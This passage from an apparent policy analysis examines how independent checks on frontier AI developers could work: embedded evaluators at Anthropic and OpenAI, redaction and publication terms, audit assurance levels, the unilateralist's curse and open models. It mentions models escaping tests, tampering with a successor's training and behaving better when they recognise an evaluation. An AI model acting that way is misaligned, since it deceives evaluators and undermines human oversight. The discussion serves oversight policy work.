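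| Members have different employers | Most members work for universities and institutes | Impossible with internal staff alone |

CERN runs the collider but employs only a small fraction of the physicists on ATLAS and CMS. A physicist who embarrasses the leaders of a collaboration may lose influence there but will usually keep her university job. These projects therefore show that a shared institution can organise independent checks, but they are weaker evidence that a single employer can do so.

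A company could partly replace independent developers by having two teams judge separately whether a model is safe to release, using different tests and AI tools. It could require its board to see both reports before managers reconcile them. This would cost little compared with training the model. Once the teams have submitted their reports, they should work together to investigate their disagreements and share what they know about the system.

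Trying a different approach at full scale costs much more, since a second frontier model needs its own share of the company's computing power. Some companies will pay for it, as DeepMind did with Chinchilla, but DeepMind's managers had to approve the experiment. If there is only one developer and its managers reject a doubtful idea, no other company can try it, whereas with several developers the idea needs approval from only one of them.

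Freedom to report is the hardest part of independence to reproduce inside a single developer. A company can write the right to publish into its red team's employment contracts, but it still decides who is hired, what they can see and whether the team will exist next year. An outside organisation that employs its own staff could reduce this dependence if the company gave it the same access as an internal team.

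## Can outside evaluators working inside the companies provide an independent check?

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company, with access to non-public systems and information, but has an outside employer. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced that they were letting such evaluators in. These evaluators can see much more than outsiders usually could before, but the companies choose them and can remove evidence from their reports.

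### Why testing the finished model is not enough

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough.

A model can do harm inside the company long before its release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and testing the model alone will not reveal gaps in those procedures. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether models deceive their developers, points out that recent incidents began long before the final tests.

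A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model never misbehaves in tests it recognises, which are nine out of ten, but misbehaves in 5% of other tests and 5% of real tasks. Evaluators will see it misbehave in 0.5% of tests, a tenth of the rate in real tasks, and running more tests of the same kind won't correct the estimate. An evaluator working inside the company could instead read records of the model's ordinary work there.

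### From pledges to pilots

In September 2026, after models escaped from tests in several incidents, Anthropic pledged to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for embedded evaluation.

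On 18 September more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations responded with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its signatories, who included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, set five conditions:

- Evaluators must be independent. No developer may own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find.
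- Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
- Evaluators should be free to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and to speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only what it must to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security, and only within a time limit.
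- The company must not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and their funding must be secure even if they publish some.
- Evaluators need the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff. Sensitive data about customers and other third parties are an exception.

The protection from retaliation covers evaluators but not the employees who talk to them. Those employees may have more to lose, as the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of METR's technical contact suggests.

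Anthropic's first steps did not fully match the letter's idea of independence. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 19 September that the company would pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators. Anthropic itself said that pooled or government funding would be better.

The companies were also more cautious in private than in their pledges. On 13 October Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared trade secrets would reach their rivals. They had discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators at one company from working at another at the same time. But trade secrets can include information that evaluators need to judge a risk, so a rule that protects those secrets may also hide that information.

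Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Anthropic was also working with Accenture and SecureBio, and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. The update cited a second promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

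On 16 November OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a different task:

- Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them or their successors under control.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed.
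- Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, will examine whether OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

### What evaluators may see and publish

The most detailed public terms cover METR's work at Anthropic and the work of Apollo Research and Transluce at OpenAI. Syzov (2026) quotes Anthropic's rules on publication in a Ukrainian article about its arrangement. The OpenAI terms come mainly from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

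| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts |
| Duration | 11 weeks for a report published in November | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
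| Staff | Six people | Six people | People whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic has no veto | Two reports | One report, covering released models only |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model design | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
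| If the evaluator objects to a redaction | It may say publicly whether the redaction was justified | It may explain how redactions affect its conclusions | It may appeal to executives and to a board committee |

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November report, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI. Each accepts free computing from the company it assesses.

The November report shows how much the rules on redaction matter. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic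 redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions on risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose that important evidence was missing. Readers still cannot judge that evidence themselves, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, so a second expert might have read it differently. In its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR said that no redactions were important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. The two reports address different questions, and the speed of a company's research is especially commercially sensitive. Even so, better access for evaluators does not always give the public more to check.

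Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November report, although the redaction rights it announced in October covered only narrow categories. The difference may be because work on the report had begun before the new arrangement. Later reports may show whether Anthropic redacts less of the evidence under the narrower rule.

Transluce faces a different restriction. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models, which are the ones outsiders are least able to test. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce will also tell readers which requests for further access OpenAI refused.

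Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a test network was never disconnected from the internet. Apollo could publish this if it could verify the settings itself. Otherwise it would need OpenAI to confirm the claim. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could only report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

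### Is this employee-level access?

Several safety researchers said that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow remits and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said of conversations with staff, "They help you find your blind spots" (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

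Apollo Research can speak to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who doubts a colleague's test may not want the company to know who raised the concern.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen these relationships. It said evaluators could ask to speak to other employees and could request official statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for assessing its main safety claims.

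Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, though it expects a broader assessment early in 2027. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI may well have kept its promise under the White House Accord, but did not keep Altman's stronger promise. He still welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them and he considers the evaluators credible.

An evaluator with limited access can still find faults in the material it receives. METR, for example, can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying. Limited access does more harm when the fault is in material nobody thought to include, because an employee who knows about it may never get the chance to mention it.

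### What a full audit would require

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, before most of these arrangements, describes a more ambitious approach. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. Auditors would also compare the company's systems and practices with relevant standards. They would examine the whole organisation, including its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions, because a model that passes its tests can still be dangerous in a badly run company.

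The framework has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best practice at the time of writing. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about particular systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less trust in the company's statements and a broader assessment of the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
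- AAL-3 and AAL-4 require auditors to take still less for granted. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet.

The pilots at OpenAI seem closer to AAL-1 than to AAL-2, because each covers selected systems and OpenAI decides what to add. METR's access at Anthropic appears closer to AAL-2. Neither arrangement would necessarily expose a company that set out to hide something.

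Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when moving between auditing and industry. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions behind their conclusions and to treat a conclusion as out of date once those assumptions fail, so a report on one training run would not count as assurance about the next.

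The current arrangements meet only some of these requirements. OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, but the company still chooses its evaluators and negotiates with them. It also considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire declined, but an evaluator that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

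### AEF-1 and the law

The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to standardise the terms of outside evaluation through AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for evaluators. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. METR and SecureBio were also early adopters. If evaluators report their terms in the same way, readers can more easily see which ones had less access or faced wider redactions. However, AEF-1 cannot make a company grant better terms, and the open letter calls for such conditions to become enforceable.

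Legal duties are weaker than the framework would require. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of models with systemic risk to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, but companies can choose whether to sign it. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but does not require them to use any. Some experts told Reuters that without agreed standards and legislation, the companies could dictate how others examine their systems.

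Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments could require audits of the AI systems they buy. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees financial auditors in the United States. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. This would give evaluators a reason to be rigorous even when the company would prefer them not to be.

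### Can evaluators share the same blind spots?

Evaluation, like AI development, can become concentrated in a few organisations. METR, which assessed four developers for its *Frontier Risk Report*, now has arrangements inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and METR says it has also worked with Amazon. The flaw at Irregular showed the danger of several developers relying on the same outside organisation.

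Suppose that four developers have the same fault and that any one evaluator has a 10% chance of missing it. If each developer uses a different evaluator and their misses are independent, the probability that all four miss the fault is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. If one evaluator applies the same method at all four, the probability may be as high as one in ten. In both cases, each developer's own evaluator has the same chance of missing the fault. But with four evaluators, somebody is more likely to find it and warn everyone else.

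Evaluators also come from a small community. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI. The contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and at least nine contributors also signed the open letter. The agreement between the paper and the letter on what makes an evaluator independent is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups. People who know one another may have learned to worry about the same risks and trust the same tests.

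Outside evaluators may also use the same AI models as the company they are checking. METR used most of the free tokens it received from Anthropic for data analysis. If an evaluator uses a company's model to search that company's records, the search may miss what the company's own AI monitors miss. A rival's model might help a little, but the studies of model judges found that leading models share many errors. An evaluator may also be unable to send confidential records to a rival's servers.

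Money is another possible common cause. METR relies on donations, so no developer can cut its budget, and it has a policy on conflicts of interest. But it needs the companies' cooperation to study their internal systems. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition more clearly than the operational one. An evaluator that expects a company to invite it back may soften its criticism, even if it takes no fee.

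Even with these weaknesses, embedded evaluators are freer than an internal red team to report bad news, and they can carry lessons from one company to another. An evaluator that finds a gap in one company's monitoring will know to look for it at the next, if confidentiality rules let it use what it has learned. Barring evaluators from working at two developers at once would protect trade secrets and might bring in more organisations, but it would make it harder to compare companies in this way.

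The existing evaluators are also hard to replace with people who have no connection to the field. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stresses in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. People who understand how frontier models work often learned this from the developers or from those who study them. A team could combine such specialists with people from other fields, such as network engineers, who might question what the specialists take for granted.

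OpenAI has chosen organisations with different methods, which should help. But they also have mostly different tasks, so one may not catch what another misses. METR and Apollo Research overlap most, since both will look for misbehaviour that arises in training. If they examined the same training run separately and compared their findings only afterwards, they could begin to measure how often they miss the same things.

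## Would more developers help, and what else could restore variety?

Outside evaluators can test what developers build, but they cannot train a rival frontier model to see whether another method works better. A new developer could do that, but it could also release something dangerous. If it copies the leaders' data and methods, it will probably miss the same faults they do.

### The case for few developers

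Competition can leave less time for testing. Suppose a developer finds half of a model's remaining faults each month. With no rivals, it tests for four months, and one fault in 16 remains. If two competing developers test similar models for only one month each, one fault in four remains, even if they search independently and share everything they find. They would need two months each to match the single developer.

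But extra time helps only with faults that a developer's methods can reveal. Palmer could have examined stomach tissue for another ten years without finding the bacteria, because he was using the wrong stain.

A few developers are also easier to inspect than many. METR's November report on Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks. Doing the same work at four companies would take ten people, and at 20 companies it would take 50. Few people have the skills to do it.

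Large companies can also run tests that small ones cannot afford. DeepMind trained over 400 models, and then Chinchilla, to correct OpenAI's rule for model size. If 20 smaller companies had divided DeepMind's computing power between them, perhaps none could have trained Chinchilla. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) gives an older example. Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, did pioneering work on semiconductors, lasers and solar cells, partly because AT&T's monopoly profits paid for research with no quick return. Corrigan also cites a well-known economic study in which competition increased innovation up to a point, then reduced it.

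### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two European rabbits to hunt. Many other people could have done the same and had not, but it took only one person who thought rabbits were harmless to start a plague. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use the case to illustrate how, when any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, even if all of them want what is best.

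Suppose that N developers are each considering whether to release a model that would do more harm than good. Each estimates the value of the release with an independent random error, and releases the model if the estimate is positive. If each has probability p of making that mistake, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Bostrom and colleagues consider a case where the harm equals one standard deviation of the errors, so p is about 16%. The last column of the table shows the results if the developers vote instead.

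| Developers | Harmful release if any one can act alone | Harmful release if a majority must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 40% | 7% |
| 5 | 58% | 3% |
| 9 | 79% | 0.7% |

Adding developers makes a harmful release much more likely if each decides alone, but much less likely if they decide together. Both effects depend on the developers making independent errors. If they always misjudged the same releases, every figure in the table would be 16%. Bostrom and colleagues describe the unilateralist's curse as the reverse side of Condorcet's jury theorem, since independent errors tend to cancel out in an average but make the highest estimate more extreme.

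The curse is therefore a stronger argument for joint decisions about release than for having fewer developers. Scientists have made such decisions before. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, and they did not resume until a conference at Asilomar the following February had produced safety guidelines. But giving every developer a veto would cause the opposite problem of blocking beneficial releases. If the release in this example were as beneficial as it is harmful, five developers with vetoes would block it 58% of the time.

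Bostrom and colleagues admit that people who defied the majority have often brought progress, and that it is "not at all clear" whether more conformity would have improved history. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* treats this as a concession that the historical record does not support them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember than harmful ones. In any case, a rule about releasing models need not apply to criticism. Barry Marshall did not need a vote to publish his findings on ulcers. If he had been wrong, other researchers could have corrected him, but nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

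### The debate over a single Western project

Some proposals would merge the leading Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines how this would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

A merger would end the race between Western companies, although teams inside the project might still compete. It would also end some useful rivalry, because competing companies have reasons to examine one another's systems and publish safety research. The effect on competition with China is harder to predict. Pooling computing power might give the United States a longer lead and more time to pause for safety work. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and American politicians might find it hard to pause a project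 they had created to win a race.

A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but would also attract more serious attacks. Forethought thinks the US government could provide or require strong enough security for several projects. A reader of *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* on the forum LessWrong disagreed, arguing that several projects are only as secure as the weakest. If thieves had a 5% chance of stealing a similar model from each of four projects, and the projects' defences failed independently, they would have about a 19% chance of stealing at least one.

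Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. One of its reasons is that fewer people outside the project would have both the expertise and the motive to expose problems inside it, a concern that also applies to ordinary errors. But the conclusion rests on reasoning about hypothetical projects, and Forethought calls it very uncertain. It expects the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement to matter more than the number of projects.

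Forethought suggests two compromises. In one, a central project would do only pretraining and safety testing, and private companies would adapt its models and sell access to them. This would spread commercial power but would not provide independent checks, since every company would inherit any flaw in the pretraining. In the other, several developers would continue to train their own models but would need a central body's approval to train a much more capable one. This would preserve separate attempts at the same problem and prevent the most optimistic developer from going ahead alone. The central body could still make mistakes, but the developers could challenge them.

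### The case for many developers

A monopoly can pay for valuable research and keep the results to itself. AT&T invented the answering machine and the speakerphone but did not sell them, because it feared they would hurt its business. In 1956 an antitrust settlement forced it to license more than 7,800 patents. According to Corrigan, economists found that this increased follow-on innovation outside telecommunications by 15%. Corrigan warns that American AI could become a "digital monoculture", in which a few developers make nearly identical products with the same blind spots.

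Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, but thinks such dangers are a reason for more researchers to study it. He proposes a "research commons", where scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale computing power and access to the best models. He doesn't expect it to match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes that having less money would push its researchers towards methods the companies overlook.

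Open criticism has already corrected errors in AI. Epoch AI found DeepMind's faulty calculation in a published chart, and OpenAI's disclosure of an escape led Anthropic to search its own records. These cases support openness about methods and incidents more directly than they support publishing weights, because nobody needed a frontier model's weights to find either fault.

### Why another copy adds little

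Suppose four developers search for faults in the same kind of system. As in the earlier example, 10% of the faults lie in a blind spot they all share, and each developer misses one in nine of the others. All four miss 10.01% of the faults. Adding a fifth developer with the same data and methods would lower this share only to 10.00%. Adding a less careful developer who missed 40% of all faults, but independently of the others, would lower it to 4%.

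A company can also copy another's methods without copying its judgement about when to release a model. In Bostrom and colleagues' example, adding a fifth developer that decides on its own raises the chance of a harmful release from 50% to 58%. A newcomer that copies the leaders may therefore make rash decisions more likely while doing almost nothing to reduce shared blind spots.

A developer that copies another's methods still has some value as a check. DØ closely followed CDF's method of analysis but still exposed CDF's false signal in 2011, because it had its own data and staff. A second company can likewise catch careless errors and publish findings that the first would prefer to hide. But a government that wants to reduce shared mistakes should ask what a new developer would do differently before paying for one.

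Adding a frontier developer would cost far more than most other remedies, which is another reason to ask whether it would help. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht considers a developer built by a coalition of middle powers. No single member could pay for it, and their capital markets are too shallow for private investors to fund it. Leicht expects some readers to take the essay as a plan and others as proof that the idea would never work.

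### Public computing for researchers

Free computing time lets academics repeat experiments without asking a company for money or equipment, but it does not make their data or methods different. A university group with public computing may still start from Qwen, as many do.

The main American programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which offers researchers computing power, data, models and training. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) says the pilot has supported over 800 projects since 2024. FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million* reported that NSF planned to spend up to that amount on a permanent operations centre, although Congress had not authorised a full-scale programme. NAIRR is only partly independent of industry, because its more than 25 private partners include large technology companies.

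Europe is planning on a larger scale. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) invites bids for up to seven very large computing centres. Each must have at least three to four times as many advanced processors as Europe's most powerful existing "AI factory", according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) puts the cost at up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of private investment. That is about €4 billion for each of seven centres, while Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026.

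The European centres will not open soon. The organisers planned to select the winners in early 2027 and have the centres running within 18 months, but in November they extended one of the two bidding deadlines to February 2027. They also intend the centres especially for start-ups and smaller companies, which have little reason to check other people's results.

Some checks do not require large centres. A training run the size of Chinchilla's now costs less than $1 million, so even a modest public programme could reserve some computing time for repeating important experiments. NSF's count of projects does not show how many have repeated such experiments. Without reserved time, researchers will probably use most of the computing time for new work, because that earns them more credit.

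### Fully open models

An open-weight model comes with its weights but often without its training data. A fully open model also comes with the data and training code. Outsiders can use these to trace a mistake to its source, which may be shared with other models, though openness alone does not remove that source. If the model repeats a false medical claim, a researcher can search the data for the claim, remove it, repeat part of the training and see whether the mistake disappears. Researchers can also search the data for leaked test questions.

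The two best-known families are OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and Apertus, from Switzerland. Ai2 points out that closed companies spend much of their computing power on experiments whose results they never publish. Publishing those results could save other groups from repeating a failure, or let them notice that the company had misinterpreted it.

Such models need steady funding. NSF is contributing $75 million and the chip company Nvidia $77 million to Ai2's project to build open models for science. The $152 million total would cover about a day and a half of Anthropic's recent spending on computing and infrastructure. According to GeekWire, Ai2 has begun using the project's new computers, and it plans models for fields such as materials science, biology and energy. It is not building them specifically to check frontier developers.

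Apertus shows how hard it is to keep up with frontier models. CSCS (2026), the Swiss supercomputing centre where the model was trained, released version 1.5 in July with two universities. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that people have downloaded Apertus more than four million times, but that it still has weaknesses on important tasks. Researchers can use such a model to study inherited errors in detail, but not faults that appear only in more capable models.

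Open tools can also become a shared source of error. In October 2026 Ai2 released Olmo-core 3, software for training large models. If many universities adopt it, a hidden fault in the software could affect all their results, just as a flaw in Qwen could. Unlike with Qwen, anyone can read the code and look for the fault.

### Protection and access for independent researchers

Safety researchers may need to bypass a model's safeguards, but companies often forbid this, so the researchers risk losing their accounts or being sued. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues want a "safe harbour" to protect people who test models in good faith, follow agreed rules and report what they find. They also want better channels for reporting flaws, since many flaws may affect several companies' models.

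This remedy mainly addresses shared incentives and restricted access. An academic loses no sales when she exposes a fault, and a newcomer to the field may not share its assumptions. Apart from the staff needed to read the reports, the remedy costs a company little compared with computing. But legal protection alone does not let anyone see unreleased models, internal test results or network settings, so an academic with a safe harbour would still have missed the flaw at Irregular.

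Researchers also need to know they are studying the same model as everyone else. Anthropic's abandoned policy of silently degrading some answers to suspected competitors could have spoiled an outsider's experiment without her knowledge. A useful safe harbour would require companies to tell researchers when they restrict or alter a model's answers.

Protecting researchers does not ensure that anyone acts on their reports. The Belfer Center's study found a specific public response to only 14% of significant findings by outside evaluators, many of whom had better access than ordinary academics. Requiring companies to reply within a fixed period would at least show which reports they had considered.

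### Paying for different technical approaches

Two European competitions from 2026 show the difference between paying for another developer and paying for another approach.

The European Commission's Frontier AI Grand Challenge asked for a model with more than 400 billion weights. Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* lists further conditions, including experience with models of over 100 billion weights and a modular design such as a "mixture of experts", which sends each piece of text to only some parts of the network. Most leading language models already use that design. The Commission announced in *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) that a group led by the Italian company Domyn had won. Its model will cover all 24 official EU languages and be openly available, so outsiders will be able to examine it. The additional languages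 may make its data less like that of other companies, but the rules encouraged entrants to build much the same kind of system.

SPRIND, the German government's agency for breakthrough innovation, did the opposite and excluded incremental improvements to existing designs from its €125 million competition (*The Vision*, 2026). It chose ten teams in July (SPRIND, 2026). Some are building models of the physical world for robots, some work directly with streams of sensor measurements, and others want to build systems that keep learning as people use them. Jano Costard, who runs the agency's competitions, argued that anyone who copies the leading companies' methods from five years ago will stay five years behind them.

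Each team receives up to €3 million at first. By February 2027 the jury will choose up to six teams to receive another €8 million each. Later it will choose up to three to receive €15.5 million each. Ten approaches will therefore have only about seven months before the first cut. As in Zollman's model, a good idea with unlucky early results could disappear. Funders could reduce that risk by keeping a little money for promising teams that are cut.

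The money would not pay for a frontier model, but SPRIND says it will help the three winners raise €1 billion each. Private investors are also backing new companies. AMI Labs in Paris and Ineffable Intelligence in London each raised more than $1 billion in 2026, and Recursive Superintelligence raised $650 million.

It is too early to know whether any of these systems will make different mistakes. SPRIND required teams to promise a tenfold improvement in something such as data or energy efficiency, but a system can be far more efficient without being more independent. One team plans to train a model on the weights of other neural networks, which could pass on their faults. Several founders came from Google DeepMind or OpenAI and may have brought some assumptions with them. A system built differently is also useful as a check only if it can answer the same questions. A model trained on factory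 sensors will not have learned false medical claims from the web, but it cannot be used to correct them in a chatbot's answers.

### Disclosing a model's lineage

A developer could state which earlier models its own model came from, which other models' outputs it trained on and which suppliers provided its human ratings. This would help people avoid unknowingly relying on models that share a common cause of error, though it would not remove the cause. For instance, a hospital that uses one model to check another could avoid pairing a model with one distilled from it.

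Jo and colleagues proved that test results alone cannot show whether models are independent. Researchers also need evidence about where shared errors come from, such as the published histories that Kuma and colleagues used to trace the ancestry of climate models.

People who adapt open-weight models often name the original on Hugging Face, so Lambert and Brand could count the models derived from Qwen. Frontier developers disclose much less, as their scores in the Stanford transparency index showed.

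The European Union already requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Outsiders can grade these summaries, as AI Accountability Lab did in *Apertus v1.5* (2026). The lab gave the summary for Apertus, a project that publishes its data, full marks for completeness but only 48 out of 100 for the clarity of its general information section.

Recording a model's lineage would take very little work. But companies may resist because admitting that a model learned from a rival's outputs could lead to a lawsuit. They could also leave something out, so an auditor would have to check their account against training records.

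### Deliberately varied AI systems

An organisation can combine AI systems that work differently instead of waiting for a different developer. Singer and Garzino Demo reject two ways of seeking this variety within a single model. The "experts" inside a mixture-of-experts model train together towards one goal, so they have the same blind spots, and a model that criticises its own answer relies on the same training that produced it, so it will often overlook the same things.

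They propose three ways to vary a team of AI systems, and earlier studies suggest how much each is worth as a check:

- Randomness: several copies of one model can answer with more random variation. This is cheap and may produce new ideas, but Fortuna and Bertalanič found that asking the same model 30 times typically reduced its error by only 1.7%.
- Perspective: one copy can receive instructions to reason like an economist and another like a political theorist. In Nogueira and colleagues' programming tests, changing the style of prompt helped less than changing the model.
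- Constitution: the team can combine models with different training data or designs. This should make their errors less alike, but the choice of models matters, since GPT, Claude and Grok were together worth only 1.4 independent judges.

Singer and Garzino Demo expect the extra computing for such teams to cost little. That is true of the first two methods, but they seem to add the least independence. The third requires someone to first pay to train a really different model, so it depends on funding for other approaches. Like other kinds of forced diversity, it helps only if the added system is good enough.

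Singer and Garzino Demo also suggest that one group of AI systems could publish a result and a second group, which has not seen the first group's reasoning, could then try to reproduce it. Keeping the groups apart takes almost no extra work and prevents one from just accepting the other's argument. But they do not report an experiment on any of these arrangements, and separation cannot help if both groups learned the same falsehood in training.

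### Openness and misuse

Publishing a model's weights gives both critics and criminals the most freedom, because anyone can then examine every part of the model, retrain it, or try to remove its safeguards. Publication also can't be undone, which makes the unilateralist's curse especially serious. If nine developers hold similar models and eight consider them too dangerous to publish, the ninth can still publish its own.

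Keeping weights private protects the public only while nobody else has released an equally capable model. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Those months can be valuable if people use them to repair vulnerable software. But once better open models exist, keeping an old model closed prevents little misuse and still stops the company's critics from examining it.

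Most of the remedies can take a more open or a more restricted form.

| What outsiders receive | Open form | Restricted form | What the restriction costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Anyone can download the weights | Approved researchers work with the weights on secure computers | Whoever approves researchers can keep out unwelcome critics |
| Training data | Anyone can download the data | Approved researchers can search the data | Other people cannot repeat the search |
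| Lineage | The developer publishes it | Auditors or regulators see it in confidence | Customers cannot choose models with separate origins |
| Reports of flaws | Researchers publish at once | Researchers tell the developer first and publish after a deadline | Users do not know about the flaw until the deadline |
| Computing power | Researchers may train any model | The provider reviews projects that could create dangerous abilities | Reviewers may reject unusual but harmless ideas |

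The restricted form seems better for frontier weights, dangerous training data and instructions for defeating safeguards. The open form is better for lineage and most test methods, because this information helps critics much more than it helps criminals. Reports of flaws fall in between. A deadline gives the developer time to fix them, and the researcher can still publish if the developer does nothing.

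Forethought has more recently proposed that international projects restrict only the most dangerous AI abilities, above all the ability to do AI research, and encourage helpful ones such as forecasting. Forethought is unsure whether developers can separate the dangerous abilities from the helpful ones. An AI system that is good at AI research could also help outsiders find faults in other AI systems, so withholding it would take away a useful tool for checking those systems.

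Restricted access works as an independent check only if someone other than the developer chooses the researchers. A company will tend to approve people it knows and trusts, who are also most likely to share its assumptions. A public science agency could instead choose researchers on the quality of their proposals and reserve some places for people from outside AI. It would still need to screen them for security, but it could ignore whether the company expected to like their results.
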